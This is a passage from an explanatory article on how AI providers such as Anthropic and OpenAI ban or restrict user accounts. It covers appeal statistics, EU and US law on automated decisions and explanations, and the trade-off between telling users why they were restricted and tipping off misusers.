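The table compares this with earlier periods. The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and most of the 2025 figures come from the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The figures for appeals and reversals in late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that quotes Anthropic's data.

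| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the change alongside the figures. It may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or cleared a backlog from 2025.

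The number of bans Anthropic reversed was 0.37 percent of the number it imposed in early 2026. That doesn't show that the other bans were correct, because successful appeals are a poor measure of mistakes. The figures in both columns of this table are invented, and each column ends with 42,000 reversals.

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 60,000 (0.5%) | 1,140,000 (10%) |
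| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 48,000 (80%) | 114,000 (10%) |
| Their appeals that succeed | 42,000 (88%) | 42,000 (37%) |

Wrongly banned people may not appeal because they rarely used the account, have already switched to another model or don't know what to argue. Those who do appeal can lose if the reviewer repeats the original mistake. OpenAI says its reviews are meant "to confirm the outcome". That may just be loose wording, but a reviewer who set out to confirm a ban would probably miss mistakes.

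The number of appeals may also be low because many of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to spammers or resellers who opened new ones instead of appealing. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so outsiders can't check this. The figures also cover only bans, so they leave out users who faced stricter refusals or weaker models.

Other online services reverse a larger share of the decisions people challenge. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30 percent of 165 million appealed decisions. The comparison with account bans is rough because those appeals include decisions about individual posts, where the user can often point to the exact words in dispute.

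OpenAI doesn't appear to publish an equivalent worldwide total. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government data requests and child-safety reports but not for bans or appeals. Data on complaints from EU users is in spreadsheets that accompany OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The letter says OpenAI counts warnings together with service suspensions, so a high number of "suspensions" in the spreadsheets wouldn't necessarily mean many people had lost access.

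### European law on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the most relevant rights. Article 22 restricts a decision about a person if it meets three conditions:

- A company or other organization has made a decision about the person.
- It based the decision solely on automated processing.
- The decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" the person.

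The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) treats this as a general ban, which applies even if the person never objects. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

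The case began when a German woman, OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose its factors or their weights. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

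OpenAI and Anthropic usually calculate a risk score and act on it themselves, so they can't claim that someone else made the decision. The ruling matters more when another company assesses the user. If OpenAI almost always followed Persona's results, a user whom Persona rejected could argue that the rejection was itself a decision under Article 22. The court hasn't considered that situation.

Human involvement can take a ban outside Article 22, but only if the person really makes the decision. If an employee approves 500 bans an hour by clicking a button, a banned user has a good argument that the software decided. If a person first looks at the case on appeal, that review doesn't change how the company made the original decision, though it is one of the safeguards the user is entitled to.

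### Is losing an AI model significant?

No EU court appears to have decided whether losing access to an AI model is a "similarly significant" effect. The GDPR's introductory text gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Losing access to a chatbot is usually less serious than either, but the answer probably depends on what the provider takes away and who loses it.

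| Restriction | How strong is the user's argument? |
|---|---|
| One answer from a weaker model | Very weak |
| Teen version for an adult who can quickly verify their age | Weak |
| No advanced cybersecurity help for a penetration tester | Moderate, and stronger if other models also refuse |
| Permanent ban from an account that someone needs for work | Fairly strong |

The main argument against the user is that they can usually switch to another model, though this is less convincing if only one model can do the work.

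The amount of money at stake probably doesn't determine by itself whether losing access is significant. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, less than many chatbot subscriptions, after an automated credit assessment. The case offers only limited support for AI users because the court's summary is mainly about what explanation the customer should get, not whether losing the contract was significant.

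Article 22 protects people, not companies. If OpenAI suspends the coding tutor company's API account, the company can't use this right, but a student whom OpenAI restricts individually might be able to.

### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the ruling on explanations, which requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, since few people could make sense of it. It may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result.

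In the earlier points example, the provider could tell the night-shift nurse that it restricted her because her account was new and she regularly used it after midnight, and that it wouldn't have done so if the account had been more than 30 days old. She could then explain that she works nights, or wait until her account is old enough.

A company may object that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that the company must then show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

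These rules could change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. Its version would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. On October 21, 2026, the member states announced that they had agreed their own position on the wider package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

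### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may give some banned users another route to an explanation or appeal. It requires services that store users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking the rules, and it requires online platforms to handle complaints. These duties fit a social network better than a chatbot. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law, and in its cover letter, OpenAI promises a complaint process for "certain moderation decisions". A user can't easily tell whether a particular ban is covered.

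The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026, that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must meet additional duties by January 2027, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unsettled how far the designation covers chat as well as search. Even if it fully covers chat, individual users wouldn't automatically get a better appeal, because the new duties concern risks across the whole service.

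Social media users in the EU can take a disputed suspension to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube among the services the centre covers, but no AI chatbot.

### American law on adverse decisions

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an *adverse-action notice* when a business refuses someone credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions because of a consumer report. A *consumer report* is, roughly, information about someone's creditworthiness, reputation or way of life that an outside agency supplies for such decisions. The notice must identify the agency that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy and dispute errors.

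A provider's own risk score probably falls outside this law. The definition excludes a company's information about its own dealings with a customer, such as OpenAI's record of when someone logs in to ChatGPT. The law might apply if OpenAI rejected a customer because of a report from an outside agency that collects fraud records from many businesses.

Rights to notice and dispute could become important if AI companies began sharing flags through a central database. US banks already use agencies such as ChexSystems, which collects reports of mishandled bank accounts. Someone who can't open an account because of a ChexSystems report is entitled to a notice and can dispute the record. An AI database might have to offer the same rights, depending on what it contained and how companies used it.

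Another federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when they calculated the score themselves. A similar duty would help the nurse, but the Act covers only credit.

State privacy laws can give people a right to an explanation, but usually only for certain types of service. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act gives people the right to question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, find out what they could do to get a different decision. But it covers only certain important decisions, such as those about housing, jobs, health care and "essential goods or services". A programmer banned from using an AI model would have to argue that the model is essential, which seems difficult today.

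California's new rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover finance, housing, education, employment and health care. Like Colorado's replacement AI law, they don't list access to an AI model. A Californian may have more success requesting their data, because the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that California's privacy law gives people access to inferences a business has drawn about them, even those it generated internally. They could use this right to ask whether OpenAI has predicted that they are under 18. OpenAI could still try to withhold its method as a trade secret, and access to the prediction wouldn't by itself oblige the company to reverse a restriction.

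### Does an explanation help misusers?

The best argument for secrecy is that misusers can adapt to explanations. If Anthropic had told the people copying Claude that their shared payment methods gave them away, they could have used separate ones. If the provider tells the nurse that it restricts new accounts used at night, an attacker who gets the same explanation can buy an older account.

Vague notices don't stop determined misusers from learning the rules. Someone with 1,000 accounts can vary one thing at a time and see which accounts keep their access. A legitimate user with one account, such as a nurse, can't experiment this way, so secrecy leaves her knowing less about the rules than the people the rules are meant to stop.

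Some information also helps honest users far more than it helps misusers.

| Information | Use to an honest user | Use to a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| That a restriction applies | Can appeal instead of blaming the model | Little, because they would probably notice anyway |
| Type of flag, such as cybersecurity or age | Shows what evidence to send | Little, if they know what they were doing |
| How long it lasts and how to get a review | Can plan their work | Some, because they can wait it out |
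| Message that triggered it | Can explain or rephrase it | Moderate, because they can rephrase it too |
| Exact thresholds and weights | Little, for most people | High |
| How the company linked several accounts | High only if the link is mistaken | High |

The first three rows should be safe to disclose in nearly every case. Unlike a US bank that has filed a suspicious activity report, an AI company is usually free to tell the customer. It might need to delay a notice while police investigate a planned attack, but that doesn't justify withholding notice from a programmer when a filter wrongly flags some login code.

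The next two rows are harder because a more specific notice can help both legitimate users and misusers win appeals. Suppose a provider restricts 900 legitimate users and 100 misusers. With a vague notice, 20 percent of the legitimate users (180) and 5 percent of the misusers (5) win their appeals. If the provider also identifies the message that triggered the flag, those shares rise to 50 percent (450) and 10 percent (10).

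| | Legitimate users restored | Misusers restored |
|---|---|---|
| Vague notice | 180 | 5 |
| Notice that identifies the message | 450 | 10 |

With the fuller notice, 270 more legitimate users and five more misusers regain access, or 54 legitimate users for each misuser. The notice is worth giving unless restoring a misuser's access does more than 54 times as much harm as leaving a legitimate user restricted. The provider should therefore probably identify the message in a spam case but not in a case about making a virus more transmissible. These numbers are invented, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published data to replace them.

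If the provider has good reason to withhold details from the user, it can show them to an independent reviewer instead, much as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires for trade secrets. The reviewer could check whether the provider had confused two people who share a payment card, without telling either of them how the provider links accounts.

A short notice would be enough for the nurse: "On December 3, an automated system limited biology answers on your account because of a question about toxins and your account history. The limit ends on December 17. To have a person review it sooner, reply with evidence of your work or studies." She could send proof of her hospital job that day. The notice wouldn't tell an attacker how old an account needs to be.
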